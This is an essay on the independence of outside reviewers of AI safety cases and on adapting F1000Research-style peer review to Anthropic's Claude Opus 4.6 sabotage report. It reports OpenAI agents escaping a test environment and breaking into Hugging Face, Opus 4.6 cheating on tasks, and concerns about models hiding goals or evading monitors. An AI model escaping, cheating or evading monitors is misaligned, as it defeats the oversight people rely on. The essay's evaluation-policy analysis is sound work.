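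On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI. One of the letter's conditions is that an embedded evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The Accenture partnership appears to fail that condition because it includes the largest deployment of a major product.

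The signatories include staff of METR and of SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and is one of Anthropic's evaluators. The letter is much weaker evidence than signed criticism of a customer, which would settle the matter. It does not name Anthropic or Accenture, everyone signed in a personal capacity, and the signatories may not have known about the deal. Signing a general principle alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also carries far less risk than signing a report that a particular model is unsafe.

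Accenture's arrangement is less than three months old, too new to judge by its results. METR's record can't be used instead, because METR takes no fee from Anthropic and has no consulting business to protect. The evidence that a fee would soften Accenture's findings is about auditors and rating agencies, so applying it to AI is still an inference. Readers of any future report from Accenture or SecureBio would need to know what Anthropic paid for it and what other business Anthropic had with the reviewer.

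### Donors and investors

Evaluators that charge no fees can still rely on money from the industry. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were unconditional. Transluce took no revenue from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

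A donation from an employee is a looser tie than a contract with the employer. Employees may well give to an evaluator because they want tougher scrutiny of their company, and Anthropic's management can't order its staff to stop giving. But much of these donors' wealth may be in Anthropic shares, so a report that damaged the company could leave them with less to give. Transluce would have lost about a third of its 2025 income without donations from Anthropic employees, though nothing in its published figures shows that the donations have influenced its findings.

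Few evaluators publish rules as specific as Transluce's, but Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift. Someone who left Anthropic in March with valuable shares and gave money in April would not be in the 32 per cent. The total from people with a financial interest in Anthropic may therefore be higher.

Ties to a competitor can bias a reviewer against the developer under review. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire is assessing the main rival of one of its owners. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the case to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1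 would require an evaluator to disclose such a stake. But it bars financial control only by the developer under review, so a competitor's control would not by itself break that rule.

The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that they do. Most worries about ties concern reviewers who are too lenient, but this case raises the possibility that a reviewer with money from a rival might be too harsh. When two American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a safety-case reviewer with a stake in a competitor could submit signed objections, which others can check, without giving an overall verdict.

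### Past and future jobs

AI evaluators and AI developers hire from the same small group of people. In the earlier post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the connections between AI companies, the Forum's twelve member organisations and the charities that fund many of them. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one organisation in the network, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

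Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that the donors have given away their shares, or that former employees have sold theirs and changed their minds. He thinks this misses the point, because the public judges independence by the structure and can't inspect anyone's motives. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assess oil companies. The comparison has some force but proves less than he suggests, because a map of connections can't show which of them influence a report, and in a field this small almost any competent reviewer would appear on it.

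Bak-Coleman's second post describes a case from METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1's checklist includes a question on whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. The answer given was "No", which was correct because talks are not employment. METR disclosed the talks even though the question did not require it, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures.

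He also points to a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that researcher's recent job at OpenAI. Scientific journals usually ask about past as well as present interests. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

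A four-year rule for disclosure would be easy to adopt and would take reviewers very little effort. A four-year ban would be much more harmful, because former employees know how a developer tests its models and which questions its staff would rather avoid, and excluding all of them would leave few people who could review a frontier safety case well. Their bias is also hard to predict, since they may have left on bad terms or may still have friends and shares in the company.

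A job offer is different because the developer can make it while the reviewer is deciding what to write, and the reviewer can lose it by writing something the developer dislikes. Anyone negotiating for a job with a developer should probably stop reviewing it until the talks are over. There is no evidence that the talks at Anthropic affected METR's assessment, which was critical in places. But Bak-Coleman quotes a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which has staff imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many would, at least until they knew what part the evaluator had played.

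### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees have the strongest tie to developers, and the best-known recent case is disputed. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and it brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. METR published its report on 26 August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

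The two sides agree that the dismissals happened, but on little else. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publicly specify the violations or link them to METR.

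The researchers replied in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts, and each had a different story about the reason. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets them out:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.
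- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not finished removing the access when she asked them to.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

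The letter also denied that the three had leaked concerns about one of OpenAI's models to a news site. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Only Korbak reported that OpenAI had named contact with METR as a reason, and by his account OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, not to the contact itself. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't publish without revealing more confidential information, or it may have used a confidentiality rule against people whose work had become inconvenient. The public statements fit either explanation, so they don't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an outside reviewer.

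The effect on other employees depends only partly on which account is true. The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made current staff afraid to speak. They are not neutral, and the fear would be hard to measure. But an employee who reads that a colleague was fired over communication with METR, and can't find out what the colleague did wrong, has an obvious reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

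That would harm reviews more than losing a few signatures would, because reviewers depend on employees for candid answers. A developer could reduce the danger by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which subjects its staff may discuss with the reviewers and whom they should ask when unsure. Anyone accused of breaking the rules could then cite the agreement.

OpenAI announced Goodfire's role the following month, so it has not abandoned outside assessors. The case also doesn't show what would happen to an employee who signed a critical public review. None of the three had signed one, and they published their joint letter only after OpenAI had dismissed them. Anthropic's internal review, which two employees signed in 2025, doesn't show this either, because the company chose to publish it.

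People who leave an AI developer are not always free to speak about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Readers could infer nothing from a former employee's silence about a safety case if that person had signed such a contract, so a review system should ask reviewers whether they have signed one.

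The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, forbid large AI developers from punishing certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers. An employee who published an ordinary but serious gap in a safety case under their own name could not count on the same protection.

### Who sets the rules for independence

Developers currently make many of the rules for the people who review them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise in assessing frontier models, including how tests can mislead. They also need independence, so they should not hold equity in the company under review or depend on it financially or operationally.

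Those are sensible criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Accenture takes fees from Anthropic and does much of its programming with Claude Code, so it seems to have some financial or operational dependence, though a firm of its size might reasonably answer that Anthropic is a small part of its business. METR takes no fees, but it can't do the work without access from Anthropic. An outside body applying the same criteria might accept or reject either of them.

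Anthropic can also rewrite its criteria for reviewers and reviews. Its safety policy has had sections on selecting external reviewers, on their access and on what a review should contain. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and open to continual change, and its changelog lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. A reviewer who begins under one version may face different terms a year later.

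The US government has so far pressed AI companies harder on deadlines than on their auditors' independence. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

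Evaluators have written stricter rules for themselves. The Forum's open letter and Transluce's policy overlap, but they deal with different risks.

| Question | Forum's open letter | Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|
| May a developer pay for its own evaluation? | Yes, if the payment does not depend on the findings | Yes, if Transluce and the developer disclose it |
| May the evaluator do other business with the developer? | Not if it is significant | It may sell products and services, and must publish the share of its revenue from developers |
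| Which staff must stand aside? | Not specified | Those who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it |
| What happens after a critical finding? | Secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits | Not covered |

The letter also includes conditions that would help individual reviewers make their views known. Developers should let evaluators speak to the board without filtering and encourage them to report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. They should also limit redactions to a fixed period and a short list of reasons, such as security, customers' private data and "intellectual property". A developer could use the last of these to redact a great deal.

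The letter recommends AEF-1 as an example, but Bak-Coleman is much less impressed by it. He complains that it runs to 19 pages, while medical journal editors need about one, and that its 39 references almost all concern AI and neglect decades of research on conflicts of interest. To show the loopholes, he imagines an evaluator who once co-founded the developer, gave his shares to his sister, takes funding from a charity run by one of its investors, and accepts a well-paid job there during the review. He thinks none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this. The standard does have a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, so an honest evaluator would still have to mention them, but a checklist is partly meant for evaluators who would rather not.

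These gaps are fairly easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years, about job talks and about relatives other than a spouse or dependants. The problem of future access is harder to solve, because a developer can invite someone else next time, which leaves the evaluator nothing to declare. Bak-Coleman lists this as something AEF-1 cannot address. The secure funding demanded in the letter would let a critic keep working, but it would not get the critic invited back.

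A developer would deal with this more directly by promising, before the first review, to give reviewers access for several years whatever that review concludes. If the developer then ended access early, just after a critical report, outsiders could see the order of events and ask for a reason.

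## Applying F1000Research's rules to one safety case

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is the best document for testing F1000Research's rules, because METR reviewed two versions of it and listed its objections one by one. Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026, the day before METR began its review. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the level at which its policy required one.

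### An illustrative record

The record below is an illustration, since Anthropic never submitted the report to F1000Research. The dates and objections come mostly from METR's two reviews, but the approval statuses are guesses at what METR would have chosen. In the illustration, Anthropic posts the second version on the day it actually sent that version to METR, and METR posts each report as soon as it is ready.

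| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 10 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Label on posting | Awaiting Peer Review | Approved with Reservations, carried over from version 1 |
| Report attached | METR, 25 February | METR, 4 March |
| Reviewers' names | Required, though METR gave none | Required, though METR gave none |
| Declared interests | Free access to Anthropic's models; non-disclosure agreement | The same |
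| Status | Approved with Reservations | Approved with Reservations |
| Objections open | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Objections closed privately | 3 | 2 |
| Passages withheld from the public | 5 | 5 |
| Developer's reply | Private answers to METR's questions, then a revision | None published |

F1000Research might have rejected METR as a reviewer because METR depends on Anthropic for access. Even if it had accepted METR, the report would have needed more than one reviewer to pass peer review. Anthropic's own stress-testing team also reviewed the report and showed METR a draft, but F1000Research would have excluded that team. With only METR's review, the report would have stayed at one "Approved with Reservations" until somebody found more reviewers.

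METR checked the five withheld passages and thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It had minor objections to two of the labels. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property, and METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Readers of a public record would need this kind of check, because they can't tell whether a label fits a passage they haven't seen.

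The totals don't show what happened to each objection. A useful record would list them all, with entries like these:

| METR's objection | Severity | After version 1 | After version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals could come from other stages of training | Significant | Open | Closed by the revision |
| Nobody had properly measured how well the model reasons without writing its reasoning down | Significant | Open | Open |
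| The case should assume that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Significant | Open | Open |
| A check of training tasks for incentives to seek power was incomplete | Minor, at first significant | Open | Open |
| Messages between copies of the model could look harmless to monitors | Minor | Open | Partly closed |
| Anthropic left out the result of a test of rare, deliberate failures | Minor | Closed privately | Closed by the revision |
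| It was unclear whether the model writes down its reasoning when it cheats | Minor | Closed privately | Closed privately |

The test of rare failures is an example of a private answer becoming public. Anthropic had reported only that it had not got the model to try its best on the test, so the result meant little. It told METR privately that the model had done badly, and METR withdrew the objection. Anthropic then added information to the second version, and METR removed the entry. A separate label in the record for objections "closed privately" would let readers see which answers the developer had not yet published.

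A reviewer can also publish details that the developer left out. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says that the company's check of training tasks failed to run on "a small minority" of them. METR put the figure at 4 per cent and added that Anthropic's staff had looked over the unchecked tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest.

Counting objections can mislead too. Four of the six significant objections still open after the second version come from a single doubt about whether Anthropic's tests would catch a model with bad goals. If Anthropic had answered that doubt convincingly, all four might have closed. METR had some grounds for the doubt. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of METR's long software tasks.

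### Three verdicts instead of one

Approved with Reservations is the status that fits the sabotage report most closely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Not Approved would be too harsh, but it had too many significant objections for Approved. Both versions would have received the same status, although METR dropped eight objections between them.

METR's May review is harder to classify. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". F1000Research asks reviewers whether the results support the conclusions, and METR judged that they did not, so the status should probably be Not Approved. A reader who saw only that status might think METR considered the model dangerous. If METR had chosen Approved with Reservations to avoid this, the reader would not have learned that METR found Anthropic's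 evidence inadequate.

Three separate verdicts would solve this problem:

- Conclusion: does the reviewer believe the main claim, given everything they know?
- Argument: would the conclusion follow if the evidence were as good as the developer believes?
- Evidence: is the evidence in the document strong enough?

The table applies them to two of METR's reviews and to the review of DeepMind's safety case by Barrett and colleagues. The entries are interpretations, since none of the reviewers used these categories.

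| Review | Conclusion | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage, March 2026 | Agrees | Significant gaps | Weak on whether the model could hide its goals, and on the upper limit of its abilities |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Agrees | Overlooks AI greatly speeding up research before it fully automates it | Inadequate |
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No verdict | A central premise fails | Moderate for DeepMind's own tasks, weak for real use |

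METR already rates each claim for analytical rigour, adequacy of information and agreement. The information rating measures how clearly the developer explained its evidence, not whether there was enough of it. METR therefore rated the information "sufficient" for every claim it scored for information, even though it also wrote that Anthropic had "very limited evidence" of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Someone who read only the ratings could easily miss how limited that evidence was.

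A developer will probably quote the most favorable verdict. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR had agreed with it in May. Printing the three verdicts together in the official citation, where F1000Research prints its statuses, would make selective quotation easier to spot. Deployment decisions should depend mainly on the verdicts on argument and evidence, because the burden of proof is on the developer. A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion for their own reasons hasn't shown that the developer can judge its next model correctly.

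### Two approvals out of ten

An article passes on F1000Research with two Approved statuses, or with one Approved and two Approved with Reservations. Suppose a safety case contains a fatal flaw, and make four assumptions:

- Each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of missing the flaw, independently of the others.
- Reviewers who miss the flaw choose Approved, and those who find it choose Not Approved.
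- A Not Approved status doesn't block a pass, as seems to be the case under F1000Research's rules.
- The developer doesn't revise the case.

With two reviewers, the case passes only if both miss the flaw, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. With ten reviewers, the case fails only if at most one reviewer misses the flaw. The chance that nobody misses it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or about 4 per cent. The flawed case therefore passes about 95 per cent of the time, even though, on average, six of the ten reviewers find the flaw and reject the case.

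| Number of reviewers | Chance that the flawed case passes under F1000Research's rule | Chance that it passes if one reviewer who finds the flaw can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 35% | 6% |
| 5 | 66% | 1% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.01% |

Under F1000Research's rule, extra reviewers make a flawed case more likely to pass. A developer could keep adding reviewers until two approved, which would take five on average, rather than planning on ten from the start.

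The results are worse if reviewers soften their verdicts, as those who signed their reviews for the British Journal of Psychiatry seem to have done. If everyone who finds the flaw chooses Approved with Reservations instead of Not Approved, the safety case needs only one Approved from three reviewers to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 35 to 78 per cent. The assumed 40 per cent chance of missing the flaw may also be too low, since the BMJ's reviewers missed about three-quarters of the weaknesses that Godlee and colleagues had added to a paper, though not all of those were fatal.

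The least realistic assumption is that reviewers miss flaws independently, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of all fatal flaws are obvious, and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of them, while the other half are obscure, and each reviewer misses 70 per cent of those. The average miss rate is still 40 per cent, but the chance that all ten reviewers miss a flaw rises from about 0.01 per cent to 1.4 per cent. F1000Research's rule would let nearly every obscure flaw through. Inviting reviewers from different fields would probably help more than inviting more reviewers from the same field.

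One unanswered defeater, meaning a specific reason why the argument fails, should outweigh any number of approvals. An approval means that a reviewer looked for a fatal flaw and didn't find one, which happens fairly often even when the flaw is there. If the defeater is correct, the argument fails no matter how many reviewers approved it.

Reviewers make mistakes. If each of ten reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of raising a mistaken fatal objection, about 65 per cent of sound safety cases will receive at least one. A rule that let any objection block a case permanently would be unworkable. The developer needs a chance to answer, and two other reviewers could then decide whether the answer is good enough and sign their reasons. Their task would usually be easier than the objector's, because they would be judging a flaw that someone had already pointed out. The developer shouldn't make the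 decision, and leaving it to the objector alone would give one stubborn person a veto.

*why ai evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and argues that reasonable disagreement among experts about whether a research programme could lead to human extinction should be enough to interrupt it. On this view, AI evaluators have the burden of proof backwards when they let companies continue until someone demonstrates a danger. That is right for safety cases, but experts disagree about nearly every frontier model, so a rule based on general disagreement would stop them all, however good the safety case. Some people would welcome that, but it is an argument for a pause rather than a way to review safety cases. Asking reviewers for a specific defeater at least gives the developer something to answer.

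The record should also show which parts of the safety case would fail if each objection were right. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had written that this was one of three claims supporting its view of the model's goals, and that none was sufficient alone. Losing it would also make another of the three, that the tests had found no dangerous goals, much weaker evidence, because the model might have hidden them. Anthropic would then have to rely mainly on its general expectations about how it trains models, and on its safeguards. METR still agreed with the conclusion, so it evidently didn't think this doubt was enough to overturn it.

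### What a version has to identify

While a version of a journal article is just a text, a safety case also describes a model, its safeguards and how people use it, each of which can change without the others.

The document changes most often. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists corrections on 6, 10 and 17 February and mentions no change to the model. Most were trivial, such as a test score that went from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. But on 10 February Anthropic also changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a promise about models above a certain level. Anthropic said this matched the wording of its original promise, but the new wording covers fewer models, so a reviewer would want to know which version a report refers to.

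The model can change without a new document. Anthropic warned in the sabotage report that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. It expected to repeat at least some of its alignment tests for nearly every newly fine-tuned model. The exception was a small patch that used less than 5 per cent of the original fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic had good reason to expect would not change behaviour substantially. "Claude Opus 4.6" is therefore too imprecise a label if a developer can retrain a model without renaming it.

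Safeguards can change while the document and the model stay the same, and they can cover less than readers assume. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons, which ended in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. A safety case that listed those filters without saying which conversations they covered would have misled readers throughout that time. The sabotage report excluded deliberate misuse by people, so the gap did not affect it, but it describes safeguards for autonomous coding agents as "evolving rapidly".

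The model's uses are the hardest part to track, because customers can change them without telling the developer. Anthropic's case assumed that no major government relied on Claude so heavily that the model could sway that government's most important decisions. Anthropic had made a similar assumption about other large AI developers in its 2025 pilot report but left it out of this one, and METR wanted it included. If a rival began using Claude for much of its research, the case would weaken even though Anthropic had changed nothing.

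A full label for the first version might read as follows:

- Document: sabotage report, public text of 10 February 2026, with five passages withheld.
- Model: Claude Opus 4.6 as first released, plus any small patches, listed by date.
- Safeguards: among others, an AI monitor that checks at least 10 per cent of the coding agent's edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff.
- Uses: inside Anthropic, by the public, by governments and by other companies, with no government or rival developer relying on it heavily.

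A reviewer could then sign a report on that combination only. Jurkovic and colleagues did part of this in October by opening their review with a short statement of what they had read, what access they had and what rights Anthropic held. Since July, Anthropic's risk reports have also had a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and each report describes the company's models and practices as they stood on that date. Readers can therefore tell what period a verdict refers to, but the description can be a month old before anyone outside starts to review it.

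### When an old review should lapse

F1000Research's practice of carrying old statuses forward would not suit safety cases. An approval should cover only the combination of document, model, safeguards and uses that the reviewer judged. If any part changes in a way that matters, the approval should lapse until a reviewer confirms that it still holds.

Anthropic has already done much of the work of deciding which changes matter. Its sabotage report lists 13 claims that the case depends on, each with an example of what could invalidate it. Several of the examples are specific enough to use as triggers:

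- Anthropic releases a newly fine-tuned model for broad use, even if only inside the company.
- A new model scores above 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed.
- A new model has had at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains as much from its initial training as it would from a fivefold increase in computing power.
- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a new model is doing in a setting where it could commit sabotage.

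Anthropic wrote these for deciding whether the report still applied to later models, but they would also work for cancelling an outside review. Their main weakness is that only Anthropic can observe most of them. A fixed expiry date would guard against changes that the developer fails to notice or report. Six months would be reasonable for Anthropic, which plans to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

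Approvals should expire unless a reviewer renews them, but open objections should carry over to new versions until someone answers them or shows that they no longer apply. Otherwise, a developer could get rid of an awkward defeater by posting a new version and waiting for the old reviews to expire. This rule reflects the developer's burden of proof, and it would also spare reviewers from finding the same flaw twice.

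A review can also become out of date even if it is still correct. When METR's reviews of the sabotage report appeared in March, Anthropic had already issued a broader risk report that also covered Opus 4.6, so it had two current documents on the same model. In August, Anthropic published another report and raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web.

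METR's March verdict on Opus 4.6 may still have been correct at that point. But someone who found it in September would have read that the risk was "very low but not negligible" without learning that Anthropic now rated the risk from its models as higher. The record should label such a review "superseded" and link to the newer report. The label "lapsed" should apply only to a review whose assumptions no longer hold.

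### Waiting for review while people use the model

A delay in reviewing a journal article usually harms no one. But Opus 4.6 was already in public use when Anthropic published the sabotage report, and METR's reviews came out 30 days later. If METR had posted its first draft as soon as it was ready, the wait would have been 15 days. Under F1000Research's rules, the report would have been marked "Awaiting Peer Review" throughout the wait, while people were using the model.

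Anthropic's current policy doesn't remove the wait. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each risk report after considering any outside feedback received by then. The company must send the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information needed to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Both of METR's reviews of the August report took longer than 30 days, though that target may not have applied. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing outside reviews before the board sees the report.

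Delaying the public release until the first review is in would help with some risks, such as public misuse of the model. It would do less to prevent sabotage by the model, because many of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered involve its own use of Opus 4.6, which began before the release. A review meant to prevent sabotage would therefore have to come before wide internal use, when the developer knows least about how the model behaves.

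A full review before every internal use would be slow, and a developer might respond by writing thinner safety cases. Splitting the review would be more practical. Before wide internal use, a small group of reviewers could spend a few days looking only for fatal flaws, and the developer would have to answer any they found before going ahead. The full review could follow within a month or so. For a model in use, the label "Awaiting Peer Review" should come with that deadline, and if the review were late, the developer would have to restrict the model until it arrived.

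### Evidence before verdicts

All of this assumes that reviewers should give verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is young and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developers. Companies' claims are also mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views.

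Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra expects three benefits from this:

- Companies could copy each other's safety methods. They find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn mostly from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have less to gain from moving fast.
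- Other people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, it is hard to tell whether the investigation was any good, and easy for a company to hire someone friendly.

The third benefit matters most here because it does not require reviewers to be free of ties. If METR publishes its evidence, readers can check whether dependence on Anthropic has made its judgement more lenient. The next reviewer can also compare Opus 4.6's successor with a good measurement of how often Opus 4.6 cheated, whereas an approval of Opus 4.6 would be of little use to them.

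Two other essays support parts of this view. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish the evidence on risk and the biggest problems in their own practices, instead of arguing that they are safe. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that one organisation perhaps shouldn't both generate facts and analyse evidence, because the two need such different skills. F1000Research's reviewers mainly analyse evidence that others have produced, while METR has done both at Anthropic.

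However, somebody still has to decide whether to deploy the model. A board member, a regulator or a large customer usually can't work through hundreds of pages of test results, and if reviewers give no verdict, the developer's own conclusion is likely to prevail. A published verdict also makes criticism harder to ignore. METR's statement in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion was easy to understand and quote.

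Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment of research speed are a harder test for Cotra's proposal. The first benefit Cotra lists, that competitors can copy safety methods, is part of the problem, because the same evidence may also help them copy whatever made the research faster. The conflict is probably smaller for subjects such as monitoring, where competitors mostly learn how to be safer. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out complete openness. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code, but Cotra thought that for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

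In October, Anthropic proposed a compromise in which outside evaluators would see confidential information and then publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions". This is sensible, but when a developer withholds most of the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, which Cotra wanted to avoid.

For a safety case, it is probably best to publish the evidence first and the verdicts afterwards, with each verdict linked to the evidence it rests on. If the evidence is public, others can use it to dispute a reviewer's verdict. If it has to stay confidential, readers must rely more on the verdict, so the reviewer should sign it and mark which parts depend on material that readers can't see. A second reviewer from an organisation without the same ties could then examine the confidential material and publish a separate verdict before reading the first one.
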